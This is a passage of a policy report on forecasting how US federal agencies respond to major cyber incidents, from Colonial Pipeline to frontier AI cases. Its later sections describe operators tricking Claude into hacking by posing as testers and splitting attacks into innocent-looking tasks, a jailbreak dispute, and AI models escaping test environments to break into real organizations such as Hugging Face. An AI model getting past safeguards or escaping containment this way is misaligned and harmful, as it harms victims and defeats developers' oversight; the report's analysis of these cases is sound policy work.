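The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS best known for screening airline passengers, also oversees the security of pipelines, including their computers. Before the attack, it relied on voluntary guidelines and reviews. The country has more than 2.7 million miles of pipeline. GAO reported in 2018 that TSA's pipeline branch had the equivalent of 14 full-time staff in fiscal years 2012 and 2013, one in 2014, and six from 2015 through 2018. TSA officials told GAO that they had too few staff to do more reviews.

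TSA had not yet done its detailed review of Colonial's computer security. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, blamed the delay on the pandemic and an office move, and denied press reports that the company had refused the review. He doubted that it would have found the old remote-access account the attackers used, which needed only a password, because the review worked largely like a questionnaire.

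TSA dropped its voluntary approach three weeks after the attack. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Gordon, 2021), GAO's testimony to the Senate, describes the two directives that followed. The first, issued on May 28, required certain operators to compare their security with TSA's guidelines and report the gaps, name a cybersecurity coordinator, and report attacks to CISA. The second, issued on July 20, went further, requiring specific protective measures, a contingency plan and a yearly review of the design of each operator's systems.

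Blount had welcomed mandatory standards in June, though Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021) noted that the details were still undecided. Operators then complained that the July directive prescribed particular technical steps, some of which suited office computers better than pipeline controls. In July 2022 TSA reissued the directive in a more flexible form that set required results and let each operator propose how to achieve them.

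TSA's record would have misled a forecaster, because the agency had relied on voluntary guidelines since 2011. Allison and Zelikow's exception applies because the failure was so public that outsiders demanded change. TSA also already had the legal power to issue rules, so it did not have to wait for Congress. After a visible failure, a regulator with an unused power like this is a good candidate to issue new rules quickly, and the first version will probably need revision.

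### Which failures the case contains

The clearest mismatch between procedure and incident was TSA's pipeline incident plan, which dated from 2010. In 2019 GAO recommended updating it for newer threats, including cyberattacks, and Gordon reported that TSA had still not fully done so in June 2021. The organizational process model would have predicted that the plan would be of little use. The FBI's control of the evidence may be a second mismatch, because secrecy that protects an investigation can delay warnings to other companies.

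The advice on ransoms looks more like a coordination failure. The FBI had long urged victims not to pay. Blount knew this but did not believe the FBI had raised the subject on the first day. On May 10, two days after Colonial paid, Neuberger called payment a private-sector decision and said the administration had offered no further advice. A reporter immediately asked whether the government was reconsidering the FBI's position. The two messages may also reflect different interests, since investigators want to discourage future attacks and the White House needed fuel deliveries to resume.

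The bureaucratic politics model would have predicted some competition over regulating pipeline cybersecurity, but the public record contains little evidence that agencies fought over it. E&E News' *Pipeline hack exposes federal holes in U.S. cyber oversight* reported that the attack had raised questions about who was watching pipelines. On May 10 the chairman of FERC called for mandatory cybersecurity standards for pipelines, which TSA oversaw. Asked the next day whether he agreed, Mayorkas said only that discussions were under way, and his department issued the rules 17 days later.

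### Visible and hidden harm

The White House convened a joint group on the first day after both SolarWinds and Colonial, so public harm did not much affect that step, but it had a larger effect on who spoke and who took the blame. Aides briefed Biden on Colonial within about a day, and a White House briefing on May 12 said three cabinet secretaries were due to brief the whole House and Senate that day. The FBI named DarkSide on day three, while officials took 23 days to make even a hedged statement about Russia, though a ransom demand gives investigators more to work with than quiet spying does. When Senator Portman pressed officials about accountability after SolarWinds, the government's chief information security officer, Christopher DeRusha, answered by describing a coordination group, according to HSGAC. At the June hearing on Colonial, the only witness was the company's chief executive,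 and senators questioned him about passwords and the dividends he had paid to the owners. The evening the pipeline restarted, Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that officials had been preparing since SolarWinds. The timing may have been a coincidence, but drafts already in circulation are a good place to look for what a president will announce during a visible crisis.

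## Evidence from other incidents and from exercises

The White House formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for SolarWinds and a less formal group for Colonial Pipeline. Two cases are too few to show which response is more common. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a comparison set of past incidents similar enough to the one being forecast. The share of those incidents in which an outcome occurred is the outcome's base rate.

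### Choosing the cases

The forecaster should write the rules for inclusion before picking cases, and the rules should not mention how the response went. Anyone who collects incidents by searching for "coordination failure" will find a failure in every one. The set below uses four rules:

1. The incident exposed or disrupted civilian computers in the United States, and at least two federal agencies responded publicly.
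2. It need not have involved an attacker. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, points out that Directive 41 defines an incident by its harm, so a dangerous flaw or a faulty update can qualify.
3. At least a year has passed since the public learned of it, so that new rules have had time to appear.
4. The public record includes more than the agencies' press releases, such as a hearing, a review or the victim's own account.

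The one-year rule excludes the November 2026 outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. It also excludes the break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026, so predictions can be checked against them.

Eight incidents join SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline:

- the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) breach of 2015, in which hackers copied the background-check records of about 21.5 million people;
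- the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange email servers, which overlapped with the SolarWinds response;
- Log4j, the flaw that came to light in December 2021 in a free component of thousands of programs;
- MOVEit, a file-transfer product that criminals used in 2023 to steal data from thousands of organizations, including parts of the Energy Department;
- the 2023 Exchange Online breach, in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and others;
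- the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims;
- the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers;
- Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into telephone companies, at least eight of them American according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024).

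Many other incidents would pass the same rules, so the selection still involves judgment. It favors incidents that people wrote about at length.

### Coding the outcomes

Each incident gets the same four questions, with definitions strict enough that two people working separately should mostly agree.

An incident counts as first found outside government if a company or researcher recognized it before any US federal agency did. Only a formal Cyber Unified Coordination Group counts as a coordination group. A lead dispute means officials of two agencies publicly made rival claims to run the response, or a later review found that they had made such claims. New rules are binding federal laws, orders or regulations that were adopted within a year of the incident and that officials linked to it. Proposals and orders to fix the flaw itself do not count.

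"None known" means that nobody has reported such a thing, though it may have happened in private. "Unclear" means that the evidence conflicts.

| Incident | First found outside government? | Coordination group? | Lead dispute? | New rules within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2015 | No | Not applicable | None known | Yes |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Exchange Server, 2021 | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes |
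| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Yes | No | None known | Yes |
| Log4j, 2021 | Yes | None known | None known | Unclear |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Yes | None known | None known | No |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | No | None known | None known | No |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Yes | None known | None known | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes | None known | None known | No |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
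| **Count** | 7 yes, 2 no, 1 unclear | 3 yes, 1 no, 5 none known, 1 not applicable | 0 yes, 9 none known, 1 unclear | 5 yes, 4 no, 1 unclear |

Some cells in the table required judgment. The OPM cell on the coordination group is blank because Directive 41 came a year later. The Log4j cell on rules is marked unclear because the government tightened its software requirements in 2022, mainly to carry out an order that predated the flaw. For Salt Typhoon, CISA's former director said that the agency's own staff first saw the hackers on federal networks, but also that tips from industry helped reveal the attack on telephone companies.

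The definitions also affect the counts. Colonial Pipeline would become a "yes" if the definition included any joint group convened by the White House. Salt Typhoon would change to a "no" if a rule had to stay in force to count. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that telephone companies had to secure their networks and certify each year that they had a plan to do so. Ten months later a new majority reversed the ruling in a party-line vote, according to The Record's *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon telecom breaches* (2025). The FCC (2025) said the earlier ruling was based on a misreading of the law.

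### Patterns in the table

All three formal coordination groups dealt with hacking by a foreign government. None is known to have formed for extortion, theft by criminals or an accident, even though Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike disrupted the lives of far more people than SolarWinds did. The extent of public disruption therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the White House forms such a group.

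Exchange Online is an exception among the spying cases because there is no sign of a group, even though the hackers reached a cabinet secretary's email. This may be because Microsoft could close the hole itself, and did so within about a week of discovering the forged logins. After SolarWinds, Exchange Server and Salt Typhoon, many separate owners had to clean up their own networks. This explanation fits the table, but it comes from three cases, so forecasters should treat it as tentative.

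The groups also formed at different speeds. Officials set up the SolarWinds group within three days of the disclosure. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the White House reportedly set up the Salt Typhoon group on October 8, 2024, about two weeks after The Wall Street Journal named the hackers. The Nightly's *White House forms emergency team to deal with China espionage hack* reported that creating that group took a meeting of deputy secretaries.

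The five cases with new rules involve only four separate decisions, because officials tied President Biden's May 2021 executive order to both SolarWinds and Exchange Server. How a regulator's powers work seems to matter as much as the size of the harm. TSA could issue pipeline directives within weeks, but Health and Human Services had to seek public comment before changing its security rule. Its response to Change Healthcare and other attacks was a proposal, issued ten months after the Change Healthcare attack.

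### The Log4j and Exchange Online reviews

The best evidence on two of these cases comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021, and its first members joined in February 2022. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, explains that the board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) draws on evidence from nearly 80 organizations and individuals. It traces the discovery of the flaw to an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba, who reported it on November 24, 2021, to the nonprofit foundation behind Log4j. News of the flaw leaked on December 9, and the foundation rushed out a fix the next day.

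The agencies then acted much as one would predict from a list of their procedures. CISA urged everyone to update on December 10 and opened a website with a list of affected products on December 13. The FBI asked victims to come forward on December 15. CISA issued an emergency directive on December 17, and by December 22 the FBI, CISA, the NSA and four allied countries had published a joint advisory. On January 4 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, threatened to use its existing powers to pursue companies that failed to fix the flaw.

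In a new part of the response, CISA set up chat channels with technology companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership it had recently founded. Members gave CISA 17 analyses days before publishing them. Like NASA during Apollo 13, CISA improvised with something it had already built. The response still took a lot of work for most organizations. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

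The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives a rare view of how agencies learn of an intrusion from one another. The State Department had paid Microsoft for extra logs and built its own alerts from them. On June 16, 2023, those alerts led its staff to call Microsoft. By June 19, State had confirmed the break-in with help from the NSA, CISA and Microsoft. The FBI did not learn of it until June 21.

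The order was reversed in the Colonial Pipeline incident, where the FBI heard before CISA did. Much of the difference comes from the type of victim. CISA was already searching the State Department's networks for intruders as a routine service. The FBI is therefore likely to hear first from an extorted company, but not necessarily from a federal agency.

The review also documents a likely coordination failure. The FBI and CISA separately analyzed the same copy of a server the hackers had used, and the board recommended ways to stop duplicate investigations, "even within U.S. government and allied partner agencies." Some of the duplication may have been useful, since a second analysis can catch mistakes in the first. Microsoft put off contacting CISA until it had confirmed more details, and CISA eventually approached the company itself.

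Agencies adjusted one routine during the response, which was how they notified victims. Microsoft had warned people whose email the hackers had read, but some took the warnings for spam. The FBI had begun by notifying the officials with the most sensitive information, and then decided to notify every account owner it had identified.

### How the board ended

The board had no power to demand documents and took no new cases on its own initiative. Even so, it completed three reviews, including one of the hacking group Lapsus$. It had begun to examine Salt Typhoon when DHS dismissed its members in January 2025, describing this as a way to save money. A member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that the review was at an early stage, and a former member expected any successors to have to start again. In February 2025, the nominee for deputy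 secretary of homeland security told senators that DHS would re-form the board "at the right time," Cybersecurity Dive reported. The board still had no members in November 2026.

Members of Congress have proposed replacements for the old board. In September, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a board that would investigate attacks by AI (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Hanson notes that it would have subpoena power, which the old board lacked. In November, two House members proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before January 3, 2027.

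Without the board, the public account of the Salt Typhoon response relies largely on interviews. CyberScoop's *‘Whatever we did was not enough’* draws on interviews with seven people, most of them anonymous. Telephone companies had learned of the campaign from a newspaper, and one industry source described officials from several agencies "piling on." Companies that had briefed one agency were shouted at for not briefing another. A CISA official replied that the agencies had split the work, with the FBI notifying most victims, ODNI assessing the damage and CISA helping companies remove the hackers.

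Both accounts could be true, since agencies can agree on a division of work that their staff then ignore. The companies' complaint is evidence of a coordination failure but does not show that anyone fought over the lead, so that cell stays unclear. Jamil Jaffer, one of the dismissed members, said he would have pressed the board to examine what the government knew and when, which is the evidence a forecaster needs most.

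### Biases in the set

The set of cases is biased toward failures. Congress rarely holds a hearing on an intrusion that two agencies cleaned up together in a week, so such cases seldom have enough of a record to be included. MOVEit is the closest to a quiet success. CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited flaws within two days, published a joint advisory with the FBI within about a week, and told reporters that it did not see a systemic threat like SolarWinds. A forecaster can reduce this bias by drawing cases at random from a list that CISA made for another purpose, such as that catalog, and accepting that much of the information about them will be missing.

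Secrecy probably hides disputes between agencies over who should lead. The table contains no confirmed case, but its sources were unlikely to reveal one. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, was badly placed to find such disputes because eight of the twelve members who reviewed the Exchange Online incident were federal officials, including senior people from the FBI, CISA and the NSA, which had responded to it. The board criticized Microsoft at length, while its advice to the government was mostly about security standards for cloud services. The Atlantic Council's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) recommended a public process for handling such conflicts of interest. Memoirs and inspectors' reports are better places to look for disputes, though they tend to appear years later.

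Eight of the ten incidents became public while Alejandro Mayorkas ran DHS and Anne Neuberger handled cyber policy at the White House. If the two of them liked joint briefings or disliked public arguments, that would have affected all eight cases in the table. Only SolarWinds and OPM began under other officials. By late 2026 Mayorkas and Neuberger had both left, and Rosenzweig wrote that CISA had been without a leader since January 2025, though acting officials have run it. Outcomes that depend on written procedures should carry over to the new team better than those that depend on who calls a meeting.

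### Government exercises

Exercises can fill some of these gaps because organizers can watch agencies deal with an incident that has not happened yet. The largest American series is Cyber Storm, which DHS began in 2006 and CISA now runs roughly every two years. Over several days, staff at government agencies and companies receive simulated emails, calls and news reports and respond through their real procedures, without touching live networks.

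The first exercise, in February 2006, involved about 115 organizations. DHS concluded that players handled single attacks fairly well but treated most incidents as separate events and had trouble seeing that attacks on different companies were part of one campaign. The separate groups of investigators who examined SolarWinds servers in 2020 also failed to connect the incidents. A forecaster could have used the 2006 finding to predict that kind of failure, though not the SolarWinds incident itself.

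Cyber Storm III tested an early version of the national response plan in 2010. The organizers concluded that the plan was a sound framework but that its roles and procedures needed more work, which would also be a fair judgment of the 2024 draft. Later exercises used different scenarios, and the one in 2020 simulated attacks on the systems that direct internet traffic and verify websites' identities. The department that runs the exercises also writes the reports, which rarely name the agency that made a mistake. The reports are therefore more useful as lists of recurring problems than as evidence of how any one agency behaves.

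CISA held its first exercise on AI incidents in June 2024. It was a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through their decisions, and it brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. In September, about 150 people took part in a second tabletop exercise, on an incident at financial firms, at the San Francisco offices of the company Scale AI. CISA used both exercises to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on what AI companies and the government should voluntarily tell each other.

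The two exercises leave a large gap for forecasters because they focused more on attacks against AI systems than on attacks carried out by frontier models. CISA also did not publish who claimed the lead or how long decisions took. The playbook is evidence that a voluntary channel exists, but not that companies will use it under pressure.

In a RAND exercise made public in 2025, players acted as senior national security officials during a large cyberattack that AI may have carried out. Much of what they wanted to do depended on whom they blamed. This fits the real cases, where the label on an incident decided which departments joined in. But the players were standing in for cabinet members, and such games provide little evidence of how the FBI or CISA would act in the first hours. In a separate 2025 study, Hodgson and colleagues recommended that the government keep running war games on AI-enabled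 attacks. Egan and colleagues called for regular tabletop exercises that also include companies and nonprofits.

### Does role-playing predict decisions?

Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether acting out a conflict predicts its outcome better than thinking about it. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), Green gave several groups disguised descriptions of six real disputes, including a protest by artists who occupied a museum and a pay dispute in professional football. Everyone chose from the same short list of possible outcomes.

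Participants who gave their best judgment were right 28 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, were right 37 percent of the time. Other participants, mostly students, played the people in the dispute and met to negotiate. Their decisions matched the real one 64 percent of the time.

In *Role Thinking* (2011), Armstrong and Green asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting it out. Across nine disputes, students were right 33 percent of the time and military officers studying at a naval postgraduate school 31 percent, compared with 28 percent for chance. Groups who role-played the same disputes together were right 60 percent of the time. A forecaster who uses the bureaucratic politics model and imagines what the FBI director wants may therefore gain little accuracy without other people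 playing the other parties.

Experts predicted outcomes somewhat better when they worked from similar cases. In a 2007 study, Green and Armstrong asked experts to list past conflicts like the one in question, rate how similar they were and record how each ended. Forecasts based on these lists were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts using unaided judgment. This gives some support to building a set of comparable cases, although the study covered disputes between opposing parties, not emergency responses.

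The 60 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how accurately role-playing would predict a cyber response. The tests covered at most nine disputes, and the same two researchers, who had long promoted the method, ran them. Each dispute ended in one decision from a known list, whereas a federal response consists of many decisions, some made by people who never meet, and its outcome may be one that nobody listed in advance. Role-playing is best suited to a decision that a few agencies dispute, such as whether a public warning should name the AI model.

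A forecaster can run such a session with few resources. Each player gets a page on one agency's powers, interests and fears, and sees only the information that agency would have. The group has about an hour to agree on a warning. Several groups should play separately, since one group's decision could easily be a fluke.

### How far exercises predict real behavior

In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a simulated influenza pandemic with 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. The draft report described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and over what the health department could make others do. The coronavirus reached the United States within months, and in March 2020 the White House moved the lead from Health and Human Services to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The exercise had revealed the confusion over leadership,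 but a forecaster could not have used it to predict when the president would step in or whom he would choose.

Exercises leave out many of the things that slow or distort a real response. Players know that an incident is coming and have cleared their calendars. They don't face company lawyers advising silence or senators waiting to assign blame. Senior officials often send deputies, who may be more cooperative than the people they represent. Delays and quarrels will therefore probably be worse in a real response than in an exercise.

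Exercises mostly err by making agencies look better than they would in a real incident, so failures are more informative than successes. If agencies fail to share a warning during an exercise, when everyone is watching for it, they will quite possibly fail in a real incident too, unless someone has fixed the cause. If they share it smoothly, that shows only that the staff know the procedure.

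## Where existing procedures do not fit a frontier AI incident

Most incidents and exercises so far have involved human intruders, and agencies wrote their procedures for them. Many of those procedures work just as well when the intruder is a frontier model. Others depend on a condition that a frontier model can remove, such as a few days to react or a culprit to pursue. A forecaster can find these mismatches in advance by asking what has to be true for each procedure in the inventory to work.

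### The espionage campaign of 2025

One of the best-documented attacks by a frontier model is the spying campaign that Logan Graham described to Congress in December 2025. Anthropic had noticed in September that customers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

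The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

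The table shows the order in which people found out.

| Date (2025) | Event | Who learned of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | The sustained activity sets off Anthropic's detection | Anthropic |
| The next ten days | Anthropic bans accounts as it finds them and contacts victims and officials | Some victims and unnamed authorities |
| November 13 | Anthropic publishes its findings | The public |
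| December 17 | A House hearing discusses the campaign | Congress, in detail |

Anthropic told the government, and nothing in its account suggests that any agency already knew. It did not say which authorities it contacted or on what day, so we cannot tell from this case whether the FBI or CISA heard first.

This account comes from one company, Anthropic, describing its own product and conduct. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* notes that some outside researchers doubted how effective the campaign was, because Claude had invented some of the data and passwords it reported stealing. Others wanted Anthropic to share more, such as sample prompts. These doubts are about how well the attack worked and matter less for the order of events.

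### Speed

Reporting deadlines and approval steps are based on the assumption that officials can still limit the damage a few days after a break-in. In Anthropic's example of one intrusion, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, building an attack and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Copying and sorting a database took another two to six hours. Canada's cyber agency has reported less than three hours between the choice of a target and privileged access to a cloud system. At that pace, an intruder could break into two dozen networks, one after another, within the 72 hours that victims will have to report under CIRCIA.

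A fast break-in does not always cause fast harm, because spies usually want to stay inside, and a warning after a week can still help the victim remove them. Claude also slowed the 2025 campaign by making things up, since people had to check its results. Speed matters most when an intruder wants to do one thing and leave, such as steal a database or lock a hospital's files.

Agencies can also use AI to speed up their technical work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence* describes how the agency used one AI model to stage attacks in a test environment and another to write rules that detect them. This took under an hour instead of the usual several hours to a week, and analysts then reviewed the rules. But AI models cannot shorten the time it takes for a prosecutor to clear the text of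 a warning or for a committee of deputy secretaries to find a time to meet.

A forecaster should therefore expect technical details to come out sooner than in the past, but decisions that need several agencies to take as long as before. The ten-day rule for emergency directives can still hold, because it is based on CISA's habits, not the attacker's. But more of the damage will happen before the directive, so CISA's first order is more likely to require agencies to hunt for intruders than simply to install a fix.

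### Many victims at once

Under Directive 41, officials normally grade and coordinate one incident at a time. They may treat related incidents as one, but only after someone recognizes the connection.

In past mass attacks, such as those on MOVEit and Log4j, the link was easy to see because the victims of each ran the same software, and one advisory could help all of them. In the 2025 campaign, Claude tailored its attacks to the weaknesses it found in each network, mostly using open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use. Investigators at a bank and at a chemical manufacturer could have compared their findings and found no flaw in common, even though a set of customer accounts at Anthropic linked the cases.

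An attack on 30 organizations is small compared with MOVEit. Agencies would have more difficulty with a few hundred separate break-ins that have no shared flaw, each perhaps a level 1 or 2 on the severity scale. Participants in the first Cyber Storm exercise had trouble connecting cases like these.

Agencies will likely handle the cases one by one until a developer or a security company connects them, and only then consider a joint group. CISA will have to ration its help. Federal agencies and large infrastructure companies will probably get visits from investigators, while small hospitals and schools get a general advisory. Apart from the overlap of SolarWinds and Exchange in early 2021, there is little evidence of how many such responses the government can run at once.

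### Evidence that the victim does not have

When CISA or the FBI helps a victim, investigators collect logs from the victim's computers. This works if those logs show what happened, but after an attack by a frontier model they may show only ordinary hacking tools. The operators' instructions to the model, the accounts they used and the model's replies are on the developer's servers.

A developer also has only part of the evidence. Anthropic pointed out that it could observe only the use of Claude, so a group that used three companies' models would leave some evidence with each. If the group ran a freely available model on its own machines, no developer would have any record. Just Security argues that Anthropic found and stopped the 2025 campaign only because the hackers chose a model that the company itself runs.

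The records may also be kept only briefly. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate misuse. If a developer deletes such records after 30 days, an investigator who requests them later may find nothing. The SolarWinds intruders were inside some networks for far longer than 30 days before anyone looked.

Federal guidance has mostly dealt with attacks on AI rather than attacks that use it. CISA's AI playbook and the exercises behind it cover threats that target AI models, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). In slides for a May 2026 workshop, NIST asked whether existing incident response guidance was sufficient, and gave as one example a state that uses many accounts with an AI provider to attack others. But one of the two projects it planned to start with was about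 attacks on AI. In September a House bill proposed standards for tamper-proof logs of what AI agents do. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write them.

Until that changes, the developer will probably act first. It will ban the accounts, tell some victims and some officials, and publish its own report when it chooses, as Anthropic did after about two months. The FBI can still use a warrant to get customer records from the company, as it routinely does. The FBI and the developer are more likely to disagree about when to ban the accounts, because a ban would alert the intruders and FBI agents may prefer to keep watching them.

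### Who can order a developer to act

CISA's directives work because federal agencies control the machines the directives cover. A frontier model usually runs on servers that its developer controls or rents, and the developer decides whether to suspend an account or withdraw the model. CISA cannot order either step, but another department did in June 2026.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

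Officials were responding to fears of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping hackers, rather than to an attack. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access about two weeks later, after the Commerce Department relaxed the controls.

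The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it was most likely an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Such a letter tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export and takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly on chip sales to China, though never so broadly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

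The power has at least two weaknesses as an emergency tool. It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not clearly cover it. The letter also covered only foreign nationals. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users, so a developer that checked its customers' nationality could obey a similar letter and still leave an attacker with American identity documents connected.

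Withdrawing a model also hurts customers who had nothing to do with the problem. Companies had built the models into their own software, and some use such models to defend their networks. During an attack, Commerce officials would have to weigh the chance of stopping the intruders against the certainty of cutting off these customers.

Stated policy would have misled a forecaster here. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that a June 2 executive order had asked agencies to design a voluntary review of new models by August 1. Commerce sent its letter ten days after that order. The bureaucratic politics model would have been a somewhat better guide. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. The government reportedly had no plans to treat other companies'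 comparable models the same way. These facts fit a quarrel with one company, but officials may also have believed the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said.

*OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would give DHS clearer authority to order large AI companies to shut down, suspend or slow a dangerous model. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence would also receive new powers, and that companies would have to report incidents and preserve the records. Three officials with overlapping authority could act faster than one, but they could also disagree about who should act first.

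For now, if a frontier model is helping an attacker, officials will probably ask the developer privately to act, and the developer will probably agree to suspend the attacker's accounts, since it would want to do that anyway. The developer is much more likely to resist a request to withdraw the whole model. If it does, the Commerce Department could plausibly send a letter with little warning, though this prediction is based on only one example.

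Once a developer has released a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. People can also remove its safeguards. The developer has no accounts to suspend and no way to switch the copies off. A government could stop the developer from distributing more copies, or ask websites to take them down, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Most criminals cannot afford the hardware to run the largest models, but a foreign government can. After an attack using such a model, a forecaster should expect advice to victims and perhaps sanctions on the attackers, and should give a very low probability to any order that removes the model from use.

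### Break-ins without an attacker

The threat response in Directive 41 assumes that someone is behind an attack, but several break-ins in the summer of 2026 had no human attacker in the usual sense. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said their models had escaped testing environments and hacked real organizations. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

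The agencies' procedures fit such a case unevenly:

| Agency | Ordinary procedure | Fit when a model breaks out of a test |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigate and build a criminal case | Poor, since the main federal hacking law is aimed at people who get in intentionally |
| CISA | Help the victim repair its systems | Good, if the victim asks |
| ODNI | Help identify a foreign attacker | None needed once the developer comes forward |
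| Treasury | Impose sanctions | None, without a foreign attacker |
| CAISI | Test models | Useful for understanding the cause, but it cannot compel anyone |

In mid-October, about three months after the Hugging Face break-in, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center published voluntary advice for AI companies on containing models during tests. They recommended outside monitoring tools, independent auditors, written policies on when to shut a test down, and the involvement of senior executives in decisions to pause or restart one. The agencies acknowledged that the incidents raised "novel considerations for incident prevention, response, and reporting". The organizational process model would have predicted this outcome fairly well, because these agencies publish joint guidance when they see a risk they have no power to regulate.

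The next such break-in will probably lead to a disclosure from the company, questions from Congress and a revision of the guidance. An indictment or sanctions would be surprising. The forecast should change if a model escapes and shuts down something the public depends on. No agency has the power over AI developers that TSA had over pipelines, so officials who need to be seen acting might well turn to export controls again.

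Predicting when anyone would find out is harder. Chris Painter, who heads METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Many researchers at these companies think that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Nobody has confirmed a number that large, but if the estimate is roughly right, most of these break-ins never triggered any agency's procedures.

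### Secret findings

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI described in December 2026 met none of the conditions for CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. They are in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in their joint statement that newer encryption standards were unaffected, so the remedy is to replace the old encryption everywhere. Both companies called their own schedule aggressive and expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

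Officials had no procedure for this, so they improvised. The dates below come from several press accounts, the fullest of which are *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and CAISI that their models are advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption |
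| Some weeks before December | Officials reportedly ask the labs to pause this research |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes unrelated results on newer encryption, amid rumors that AI is about to break codes |
| December 2 | The NSA urges an immediate move to new encryption, and eight technology companies support it |
| December 2 | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly say there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
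| December 3 | The New York Times reports the request to pause |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement, and the White House promotes it |
| December 8 | The NSA disputes the reports |

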